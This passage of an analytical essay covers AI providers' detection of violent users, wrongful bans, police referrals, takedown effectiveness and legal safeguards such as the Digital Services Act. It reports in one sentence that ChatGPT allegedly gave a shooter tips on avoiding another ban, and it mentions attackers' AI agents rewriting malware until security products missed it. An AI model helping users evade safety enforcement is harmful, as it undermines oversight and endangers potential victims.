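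Modern methods of predicting violence score people on a fixed list of factors, such as past convictions and age. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Seena Fazel and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of about 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. In the typical study, 41 per cent of those a tool rated a moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, compared with about 9 per cent of those it rated low. The tools did separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people, but more than half of their warnings were wrong, even in groups where roughly one person in four reoffended. An equally accurate tool applied to a chatbot's users, who are ordinary people among whom violence is much rarer, would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

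Unlike those tools, a provider can see what a person says he is about to do. A named target and a new gun are much stronger evidence than a high score. Users who only talk in alarming ways, without such details, are difficult to judge.

### Wrongful bans and reports

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse wanted pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Kashmir Hill (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that police searched his Google data under a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, which had held his emails, photos and phone number. The company said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. The reviewers made the same mistake as the software because neither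 knew about the nurse's request. The 45 per cent in the example depends on reviewers catching nearly all of the software's errors, and they are least likely to catch an error when they lack the same information as the software.

Security research is also mistaken for abuse. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse", two days after he published an analysis of the software in his own Samsung television. Eleven days later it restored the account and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that other people received warnings or restrictions for the same kind of work, and that an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". Taking apart a device's software looks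 the same whether the person wants to remove advertisements from his own television or break into someone else's. Most users, unlike log4j, have no audience that could complain on their behalf.

Some wrongful bans involve no judgment about the person. Discord, a chat platform, matches images against known harmful material. From May 2026 it banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless pictures, including chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. In a statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord said the system should have paused uploads while staff reviewed a match, but a bug made it ban the account and keep the ban in place even after staff had cleared the user. Discord said it had reinstated everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) points to a note on Discord's post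 that disputes this.

OpenAI had a comparable failure on 5 June. It said an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, but did not say how many. The log in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) shows that the company was still finding more affected users hours after declaring the problem solved. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a thread on Google's developer forum, vrbarros suspected that software had mistaken his parallel chats for a bot. Staff replied by announcing an automated unban of all affected accounts.

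In November many ChatGPT users, some of whom paid $200 a month, reported losing their accounts without warning. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published the number of bans or explained them. Some of those bans may have been correct. Most known wrongful bans are ones that a company admitted or a journalist noticed, so they show that errors happen but not how often.

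### How volume swamps the police

Even correct reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, examines the CyberTipline, through which American platforms report child abuse material to NCMEC. The tipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. According to the study, NCMEC escalated 63,892 of the 2023 reports to police as urgent, fewer than one in 500.

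Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. Many of them valued the tipline, which has led to rescues and arrests. The officers' main difficulty was deciding which report to open first. The paper describes two reports that each show a person uploading one illegal image. One investigation leads nowhere, and the other finds that the uploader is abusing a child. The officer could not have predicted from the reports which investigation would uncover abuse.

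Poor reports make this worse. Some platforms leave fields blank, or don't mark an image as a meme that thousands of people have shared out of outrage or as a bad joke. After *Ackerman*, police may also need a warrant to open any file that nobody at the company has opened. At the time, platforms had to keep the material for only 90 days, so they had often deleted it before an officer asked for more.

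The number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms could now bundle reports of the same viral image, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety*, but the complaints continued. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) reports that investigators in a New Mexico trial in early 2026 described many of the tips from Meta's automated systems as "junk" that they could not use to build cases. Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, but the law does encourage over-reporting, because a company risks a fine only for failing to report.

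Reports of threats would be even harder to sort, because many might describe no crime. OpenAI makes roughly 200 referrals a quarter, far too few to overwhelm anyone. But if a law pushed the provider in the example to pass on all 120,000 flags, and officers spent two hours on each, the work would occupy about 140 officers for a year. They would still have to recognise the 108 planners among those flagged.

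### The figures that would settle the dispute

A provider could start by publishing how many users its software flagged for violence and how many of them its reviewers cleared, banned or referred. Separate figures for violence would help because a total for the whole service could hide a poor record on it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the services it covers to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the Act.

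Police would have to supply the outcome of each referral, including whether they found a weapon, a plan or nothing. If they found serious preparation behind half of the referrals, the case for early reporting would be strong, but if they found it behind one in 50, referrals would fall well short of the 9 per cent threshold. Some people who prepare an attack would not carry it out, so the share of referred people who would have attacked must be lower than the share found preparing.

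Checking accounts at random would reveal almost nothing about missed attackers. If one user in ten million is planning an attack, a sample of a million accounts will probably contain none. Investigators would have to start with people who attacked someone, then check whether each had used a chatbot, whether the software flagged the account and what the reviewers decided. Providers could do this after every mass shooting, as OpenAI in effect had to do after Tumbler Ridge.

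The most useful figure would be the rate of later violence among people whom reviewers worried about but did not report. Like the patients New York moved in 1966, these people show what happens when nobody acts on a suspicion. If a court or regulator approved access, an independent researcher could compare their names with later arrests for violence and publish only the totals. A rate of one in ten would mean the reviewers' threshold for reporting was too high, while a rate of one in 10,000 would mean that most of the alarming talk they read was not a sign of coming violence.

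## Whether early action prevents the harm

A provider can be right about a dangerous user and still gain little by banning him. If he opens a new account that evening or downloads an open-weight model (one that anyone can run on their own hardware), the ban barely slows him, while mistaken bans still harm innocent users. The decision rule accounts for this with *e*, the chance that acting prevents the harm, but the values used for *e* so far were guesses. Researchers have measured it best for computer crime, because they can count attacks before and after a police operation.

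### Seizing the sites that sell attacks

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 of these sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that the seizure reduced attack traffic only temporarily. One booter was soon back under a new domain.

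The police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared weekly attack counts from four separate records after each wave with the counts predicted from the earlier trend and the season. After the first wave, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four records.

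Even the first result may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often drop around Christmas. In December 2021, when there were no seizures, two of the four records also showed a significant fall. If attacks did fall by 30 per cent for the full six weeks, the operation prevented about as many attacks as normally happen in 13 days.

The seizures hurt the sellers. More than half of the first group of sites returned, typically within a day, but the replacements drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits, and 23 of the 48 booters never came back. One operator advertised his source code for sale. Attacks still recovered, because the two largest booters survived both waves and new small ones opened, a pattern criminologists call displacement. Counting only visits to the seized sites would therefore have overstated the lasting effect of the seizures.

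A much cheaper measure worked about as well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using one is a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The comparison with other countries makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

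The Cambridge researchers behind much of this work do not expect a final victory. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes pushing the market back "wave after wave". *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports another wave in April 2026, when police shut 53 domains, arrested four people and began warning users they had identified.

### LockBit and the botnets

LockBit leased ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, and took a share of the ransoms. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its servers in Operation Cronos. Vu and colleagues note that the group resurfaced a week later, but it was weaker. In May the UK's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, said that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that LockBit's ransom income dropped by about 79 per cent in the second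 half of the year.

Ransom payments to all gangs fell by about a third in 2024, but the gangs also listed more victims on their websites than in any earlier year. Affiliates had moved to rivals such as RansomHub. The operation probably did lasting damage to LockBit, partly because police had shown affiliates that they had identified some of them. Whether the operation reduced the number of companies attacked is much less clear, and victims' growing reluctance to pay may explain some of the fall in payments.

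The results of botnet takedowns vary as much. Emotet, which spread other criminals' malware, disappeared in January 2021 after police took over its servers, but returned that November. Lumma Stealer was close to its usual level of activity within about two months of the May 2025 takedown, according to the security company Trend Micro. Removing the controllers also doesn't by itself remove the malware from infected machines. Millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders had taken over the addresses it used to receive orders, and anyone who regained such addresses could have used those machines again.

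| Operation | What fell | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Booters, December 2022 | Attacks worldwide, by 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Booters, May 2023 | Nothing clear | – |
| British advertisements, 2017–18 | Growth in attacks on Britain | Six months, until the campaign ended |
| LockBit, February 2024 | Its affiliates and income | Most of a year at least; rivals took over some of the trade |
| Emotet, January 2021 | The whole botnet | About ten months |
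| Lumma, May 2025 | Thefts by its users | About two months |

Even a brief drop in attacks can be worthwhile if the harm is expected at a particular time. Police time booter seizures for Christmas, when gamers attack each other most, and a botnet that is down for the three weeks before an election can't disrupt the vote. A six-week drop is worth far less against an attacker who can wait.

### What banned AI users do next

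No AI provider appears to publish how many banned users return, so the evidence consists of individual cases. For example, the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and one ShinyHunters affiliate didn't need his own account because he used a stolen key.

Changing models is also getting easier. Anthropic points to PentAGI, a free program that automates the steps of a break-in and reproduces much of what a state-sponsored group had to build for itself in 2025. Someone who loses access to one company's model can try the same program with another. The Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they didn't. If attackers can automate their recovery from a block, each block delays them less.

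These cases suggest two values of *e* for the same ban. The ban can do a lot against an attack in progress, since an intruder who loses access to the model halfway through an intrusion may not finish before the victim changes its passwords. It does much less against attacks the same person plans next month.

In Tumbler Ridge the ban almost certainly did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT, since OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed her second account. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she used it for. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation, which relied on unnamed sources and reported that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. That implies she was using it after the first ban. It is unknown whether the second account contributed to the attack, or whether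 she would have gone ahead without a chatbot.

### People who announce violence

Attackers often reveal their intentions beforehand. The US Secret Service's final report on 37 school attacks (2004) found that in about four out of five, somebody else had known of the attacker's idea or plan. Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) found that nearly half of 170 American mass shooters had revealed their intentions. But a report to the police may not be enough to prevent an attack. In about four in ten of the 63 active-shooter cases in the FBI's 2018 study, someone had told the police about the shooter's worrying behaviour before the attack.

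All three studies looked only at attackers, so they cannot show how many people talk like this and never attack, or how many attacks reports have stopped.

Threat assessment teams try to find out which people who make threats are dangerous. A typical school team includes an administrator, a psychologist and a police officer. They interview the student and others, decide whether he has the intention and the means to carry out the threat, and then arrange whatever seems necessary, from an apology to a search for weapons. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2018) examined 1,865 such cases in Virginia. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher if the team had classed it as serious. Many of the threats were to hit someone, so the result is weak evidence about massacres, but it suggests that people who can interview those involved judge threats better than chance.

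It is harder to say whether the teams prevent violence. In an earlier trial, Cornell's group randomly assigned 40 schools to use his method immediately or later. Students who made threats at the schools that used it immediately were more likely to get counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. Attacks were far too rare for the trial to show whether the method reduced them.

There is better evidence that taking away guns prevents harm, at least for suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) estimated that Connecticut's law on removing guns from dangerous people had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 seizures. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 cases in California in which a court ordered guns removed from someone who had threatened a mass shooting or seemed to be planning one. They found no later shooting by any of the 21, but said they could not know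 whether any would have happened without the orders.

### Arrests after a provider's report

The same doubt applies to the arrests of 2026. In the best documented case, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in her gym's car park with flowers and a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. APPSO's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant, says detectives compared the conversations with texts he had sent her, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May.

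After she blocked him, he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers, so the police had evidence of stalking that did not depend on ChatGPT. The evidence that he was about to kill her is weaker. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The same article dates the messages to March. If that is right, his deadline had passed about two months before the arrest. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic monitor.

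| Case | Evidence beyond the conversation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Florida analyst (OpenAI) | Repeated unwanted calls and texts to the woman; no gun, according to his lawyer | Guilty plea, probation |
| Lee County Sheriff's Office (Anthropic) | None made public; she wrote that she had a new gun | Felony charge, unproven |
| Brazilian farmer (OpenAI) | None made public | 54 days in custody, then release with a bracelet; he denies guilt |

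In the first case, the referral very probably stopped some harm, because the stalking was already happening. In the other two, the public record doesn't show whether the referral prevented a killing or whether there was only a frightening conversation. Evidence of a gun, a journey to the target or an earlier failed attempt would help to settle this, and the police could say whether they had found any of these without publishing the conversations.

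### Measuring an attack that did not happen

A provider that counts the people it reported who never attacked anyone will always get an impressive number, because nearly all of them would not have attacked anyway. It needs to know what similar people do when nobody intervenes. For booters (DDoS-for-hire services), the researchers could compare against the same market in earlier weeks or other countries in the same weeks.

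When police seize a site, its customers move to other sites, and attacks from those sites rise. Comparing the seized site with sites or users that police left alone can therefore make the seizure look more effective than it was. Comparing whole countries, as was done for the British advertising campaign, is safer if few people shift their attacks across borders.

Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) examined whether people triggered warnings about child abuse material on the dark web more or less often after a campaign began. The odds were 8 per cent lower, but the margin of error ran from 25 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher, so the data fit either a useful fall or a slight rise.

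Introducing enforcement measures in stages would help providers learn whether those measures prevent violence. In October OpenAI said that ChatGPT would become more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when recent conversations show warning signs of violence, and that its new safeguards would arrive over the following weeks (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). If a company introduces a change like this to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, it can see whether users still waiting for the change move towards violence more often than those who already have it. The same method would work for the direct police contacts that O'Leary promised Canada, if providers set them up country by country.

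### How much proof each measure then needs

The less effective an action is, the more probable the threat must be to justify it. With the earlier figures, a ban that prevents one attack in ten is worthwhile above a probability of about 1 per cent. If banned attackers return so easily that it prevents only one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the same as for a referral that works half the time. Returning users therefore weaken the case for banning people on slight evidence, but not the case for refusing a dangerous request, which is only a small inconvenience to a harmless user and keeps the provider from helping an attacker.

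The Virginia results support referring cases to people who can interview the user and look for a weapon. If police file a report without following up, *e* is close to zero, however good the evidence. If police follow-up is half as effective as the earlier example assumed, *e* is 0.25 and the threshold rises from 9 to about 17 per cent. A provider that never learns what police did with its reports cannot know which figure to use.

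Police usually have good evidence before a takedown. They bought test attacks from the booters before seizing them. The measurements matter for estimating the benefit, which should include only the weeks before the market recovers. A seizure that affects only criminals is easy to defend and worth repeating, but it is hard to justify cutting off thousands of bystanders to prevent 13 days' worth of attacks.

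The most useful study would follow borderline users, whom reviewers find worrying but disagree about referring. Leaving a likely attacker alone for an experiment would be indefensible, but a provider could randomly assign borderline users to one of two responses, such as a police visit or contact from a threat assessment team. Independent researchers would then track violence, threats and weapons offences for several years. They would need some outcomes that don't depend on police attention, such as reports from victims, because officers notice more about people they have already visited.

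The size of the study depends on which outcome the researchers count. Detecting a fall in serious violence from 1 per cent of users to 0.5 per cent would take about 4,700 people in each group. At just over 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would need nearly twelve years to refer enough people for both groups. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in a more common outcome, such as any later threat or stalking offence, would take about 200 people in each group. That smaller study could start with a few months of cases from one company, and it would give the first measured value of *e* for a referral.

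## Safeguards against error and abuse

Nobody has yet measured how often referrals are correct or prevent harm, so people targeted by companies and police depend on procedure for protection. Some writers think good procedure makes early action acceptable, and Ashworth and Zedner therefore insist on notice, an independent judge and regular review. Critics answer that procedure cannot fix a decision that a private company makes using secret criteria. Users cannot contest criteria they have never seen, and their appeals go back to the company that decided against them. The company is hardly neutral, because victims' families can sue it for failing to report a threat, while a user it reports by mistake may never find out.

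Both sides are partly right, because procedure corrects some mistakes much better than others. The father whom Google reported in 2021 could show that a nurse had asked for the photographs, and the researcher log4j could show that the television he took apart was his own. A man who told a chatbot that he wanted to kill his manager cannot show that he would never have done it. A chance to answer helps correct mistakes of fact, but limits on what others may do to a person, and for how long, protect him better against mistaken predictions.

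### Eight conditions for a referral

The October 2026 study by Cheon and colleagues sets out in detail what a fair referral requires. It builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not her employer. Cheon and colleagues assume that a company must justify any use of a conversation beyond answering it. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

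They then compared three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA's medical privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They sorted their own eight criteria into required, presumptive, and recommended, based partly on how far these rules agree. A company cannot justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can depart from a presumptive one only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. A recommended criterion gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

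| Criterion | Question | Strength | What the six companies publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a serious danger to life or physical safety? | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to such dangers |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive | Only OpenAI requires it |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent who or what is at risk? | Presumptive | None requires it |
| Basis of judgment | Does a person decide, on facts in the conversation, using published factors? | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide; none publishes the factors |
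| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police? | Recommended | Only OpenAI says so |
| Minimal information | Does the company send only what is necessary, and say what kind? | Required | Only Microsoft names the kinds and limits the amount |
| Later use | Does the state separately control punishment for the conversation itself? | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user afterwards? | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI publishes both; none promises to tell the user |

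All three sets of rules reserve disclosure for serious harm, so a danger to property alone does not justify a referral. All three also require some form of urgency, but Cheon and colleagues require imminence only by default, because a strict rule would exclude a user who has obtained a weapon and scouted a location without naming a date. Their exception applies if there is concrete evidence of the preparations and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. Only the California rules require an identifiable victim.

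The proposal adds human review because software makes mistakes and somebody should be responsible for a step that can end in arrest. It would send suicidal users to crisis services, since fear of the police can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. It limits the information sent because a full conversation may expose private matters unrelated to the danger.

The criterion on later use would require a judge's review before the state could punish someone for the conversation itself. The judge could ask whether the referral met the first four criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond sending messages. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. The review would matter a great deal in the Lee County case, where prosecutors charged a woman over her messages alone.

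The last column summarises what Cheon and colleagues found in 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Five of the six companies say they tell users when a government asks for their data, but none says it will tell users when it reports them on its own initiative. OpenAI does best only if its April safety notice, which limits referrals to dangers to life or physical safety, overrides its privacy policy. The privacy policy, updated in September, still lets OpenAI share personal data with governments to protect its rights and property, and the company doesn't say which document prevails. None of the other five companies limits referrals to dangers to life or physical safety.

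What companies publish may differ from what their staff do, and the documents show only how things stood in October 2026. The three people who judged the documents all helped write the study. All three agreed on 40 of 48 judgments at first, and on 41 after settling which documents took priority and reconsidering seven judgments. Cheon and colleagues accept that this agreement shows only that they applied their guidelines consistently. Someone who thought companies should treat chatbot conversations more like public posts would start from different guidelines.

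The framework is also too strict if taken literally. It requires a company to publish the factors that decide a referral. No company has done so, which means none of the six could justify any referral today. That includes OpenAI's report on the Florida analyst who was stalking his former girlfriend, even though she needed protection regardless of what OpenAI had published. I think publication is better treated as a duty that a company owes all its users, and that a regulator enforces, than as a condition of each report. Companies could meet that duty. OpenAI already says that trained people review a case before ChatGPT alerts a contact the user has chosen, that they aim to finish within an hour, and that the alert contains no transcript.

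### What the law gives an affected person

Users whose accounts are closed have the strongest rights in the EU. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the Council of the EU's final text, a hosting service that closes an account because of content the user provided must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. The statement must include the facts, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. This requirement does not cover senders of bulk deceptive advertising.

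Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so software cannot decide alone. Under Article 21, the user can also go to a certified body that is independent of the platform. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the user can still go to court. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) calls the Act "due process regulation for companies". He agrees, to a limited extent, that the procedure should be stronger for a closed account than for a warning label on a post.

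These rights fit platforms like Facebook better than chatbots. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which make users' material available to the public, and small firms are exempt. A user banned over a private chatbot conversation may therefore have neither right. Article 17 may not cover a ban for signing up from an unsupported country, because that ban does not concern anything the user wrote. Article 18 requires hosts to report suspected threats to life but does not give the person reported a right to be told.

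The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points out that Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might escape it by having an employee click "approve". Courts have narrowed that gap. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it when they make or end contracts, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had cut off some drivers by automated decision, because its staff had given the software's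 fraud findings little more than a symbolic check.

By the same reasoning, a provider whose reviewers accept nearly every flag may be making automated decisions, at least where losing the account seriously affects the user. A score that one AI company passes to another might also count as an automated decision. No court appears to have applied Article 22 to a ban by an AI provider.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed amendments would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the other EU institutions are still to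 come.

American law requires much less of private companies. The constitutional right to due process binds only the government, so a banned user must rely mainly on the company's own contract. Federal law also protects online services from many lawsuits over material they remove in good faith. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social media platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, but in 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to it back to the lower courts. A provider that reports a user to the FBI does not have to tell the user anything, whereas a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied it.

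### Appeals in practice

A user banned from Claude can ask Anthropic's Safeguards team to look into the ban by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a separate review. Banned users can delete their accounts and can usually export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Exporting their data spares them some of the losses that the father in the Google case suffered. But on its help page, Anthropic warns of delays, gives no deadline for a reply, and does not mention a statement of reasons or review by an outside body.

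Giving reasons matters partly because people change their behaviour when they have to guess why action was taken against them. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous and unconfirmed post by alpinisme, describes about 70 employees of an agricultural technology company losing access at the same time. They wondered whether they had been banned for discussing fertiliser or satellites, and could not tell what to avoid in future.

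SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook account in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that the case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. Meta never told her which rule she had broken, and only chatbots answered her. Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) found that AI also often handles appeals against the company's automated bans. In the EU, Ault would have been entitled to the reasons for the ban, a decision made under human supervision, and recourse to an outside body. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, counts the lack of a human to appeal to as a harm separate from the wrongful ban.

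On 28 November a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw the post. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It also described two safeguards that limit the harm from a mistake before anyone appeals. Google said it normally warns Gemini users who break its rules before disabling their access, and then disables only Gemini, so they can still use their email. But its systems for detecting hijacked accounts can lock someone out of everything. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that Noah had an audience and a contact at Google DeepMind, whereas most people have only the appeal form.

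### Abuse

Safeguards against error depend on the people running a system wanting to make the right decisions. Sometimes, though, someone wants to cut off a harmless person or silence a critic, and can use prevention as an excuse.

Officials can press a company to do something a court might not order. On 2 October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it, arguing that the app put agents at risk. Her fear had some basis, since a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas eight days earlier and the FBI said he had looked for apps that track agents. But no judge weighed that danger against other users' interest in sharing what they had seen in public. The developer sued in December. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into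 punishing speech they dislike. Users can rely on that ruling only if they find out about the official's demand. Bondi announced hers, but other officials may not, so companies should publish informal requests as well as formal ones.

Governments can also stretch the meaning of a term such as "extremism". Russian courts have declared Alexei Navalny's organisations and the "international LGBT movement" extremist. Since September 2025, people in Russia have risked a fine for deliberately searching online for listed extremist material. A provider that reported "extremism" as local law defines it would be reporting dissidents.

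In July 2025 the British government banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation after activists damaged military aircraft. The group had committed crimes, but police then arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding signs that supported it. In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban disproportionate but left it in force while the government appealed. A referral policy based on conduct, such as planning to injure someone, is much harder to apply too broadly than one based on support for a cause.

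Private individuals also make false reports. In February 2025 an American court sentenced Alan Filion, aged 18, to four years in prison for more than 375 hoax calls, many of them intended to send armed police to somebody's home. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had filed false copyright complaints against more than 117,000 web addresses to hurt competing sites. Someone who breaks into a rival's chatbot account can similarly type threats in the rival's name and leave the provider to call the police. A reviewer should therefore check for unusual logins before making a referral. The Digital Services Act makes platforms suspend people who often send manifestly unfounded complaints, but this does not stop someone from sending a single well-targeted false complaint.

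Powers can also outlast the emergency that justified them. France allowed software to scan surveillance video for suspicious events at the 2024 Paris Olympics, as an experiment to end in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had little to do with the bill that contained it. The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. The US Congress passed section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2001 with an expiry date of 2005, then renewed it repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is therefore a weak protection if legislators renew powers routinely. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter, since the Commission can impose crisis measures on the largest platforms for three months and extend them by no more than three.

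### Which safeguards must come first

A safeguard must come before a measure that cannot be undone. It can come afterward if delay would lose the chance to prevent harm and a mistake would be easy to repair. The table applies this rule to the main measures.

| Measure | Before acting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | A tested filter | Published error rates |
| Pausing an agent | A warning sign | Reasons, and prompt review by a person |
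| Suspension | A strong flag | Reasons at once, human review within days, automatic expiry |
| Permanent ban | Human review | Reasons, appeal to someone new, then an outside body; data export and a refund |
| Referral, harm imminent | Human review; minimal information | Notice once the danger has passed; a report from police on the outcome |
| Referral, harm not imminent | Human review and independent approval | The same |
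| Search, or entry into a server | A warrant, except in an emergency | Notice; compensation for bystanders |
| Preventive order | A hearing, or one within weeks if the case is urgent | An expiry date, and new proof for any renewal |
| Armed force | Independent approval if time allows | Published evidence, an inquiry, compensation |

Reviewers can skip steps when a threat is urgent, but the further ahead of the feared harm they want to act, the more procedure they can reasonably be asked to follow first. If they fear an attack tonight, they should call the police as soon as one of them has read the conversation. If they fear violence in six months, they have time to show the file to a small outside panel, perhaps a threat assessment psychologist and a lawyer. Japan's law on disabling servers follows a similar idea, with an independent commission that reviews urgent operations only afterwards.

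A provider that loses nothing when it makes a mistake can act as though *W*, the decision rule's term for the harm of acting wrongly, were close to zero. A refund and a modest payment for every overturned ban would make it bear part of that harm. Payments that are too large could give the provider's own staff, who decide the first appeal, a reason to reject it, which is another argument for review by an outside body.

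### Does notice warn the attacker?

Notifying suspects can help dangerous people as well as innocent ones. A suspect who learns of a referral may destroy evidence, flee or attack sooner, and he could learn from detailed criteria what to avoid revealing. The FBI delayed telling server owners about its operations for this reason.

The objection is strong against immediate notice of a referral but much weaker against notice of a ban, since the user can already see that his account is closed. Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish the factors they weigh, such as target, means and timing, but not how their software detects them. An attacker could then avoid mentioning his target and his gun, but without those details the chatbot can give him less help.

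One proposal for referrals is that the company tell the user once the danger has ended. The company could delay or omit this notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach legal confidentiality, but it would have to record why. The Digital Services Act already lets an authority that orders a company to hand over user data choose when the user finds out.

A cautious company can easily put off notice forever by saying that the danger has not quite passed. American wiretap law prevents this with a deadline. The people named in a wiretap order must normally be told within 90 days after it ends, and prosecutors have to persuade a judge if they want longer. A similar limit for referrals would give police three months to investigate in secret. Lasting secrecy also harms people who are not under suspicion. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of sensitive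 Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013, although they note that evidence about government monitoring may not apply to chatbots.

### How to tell whether a safeguard works

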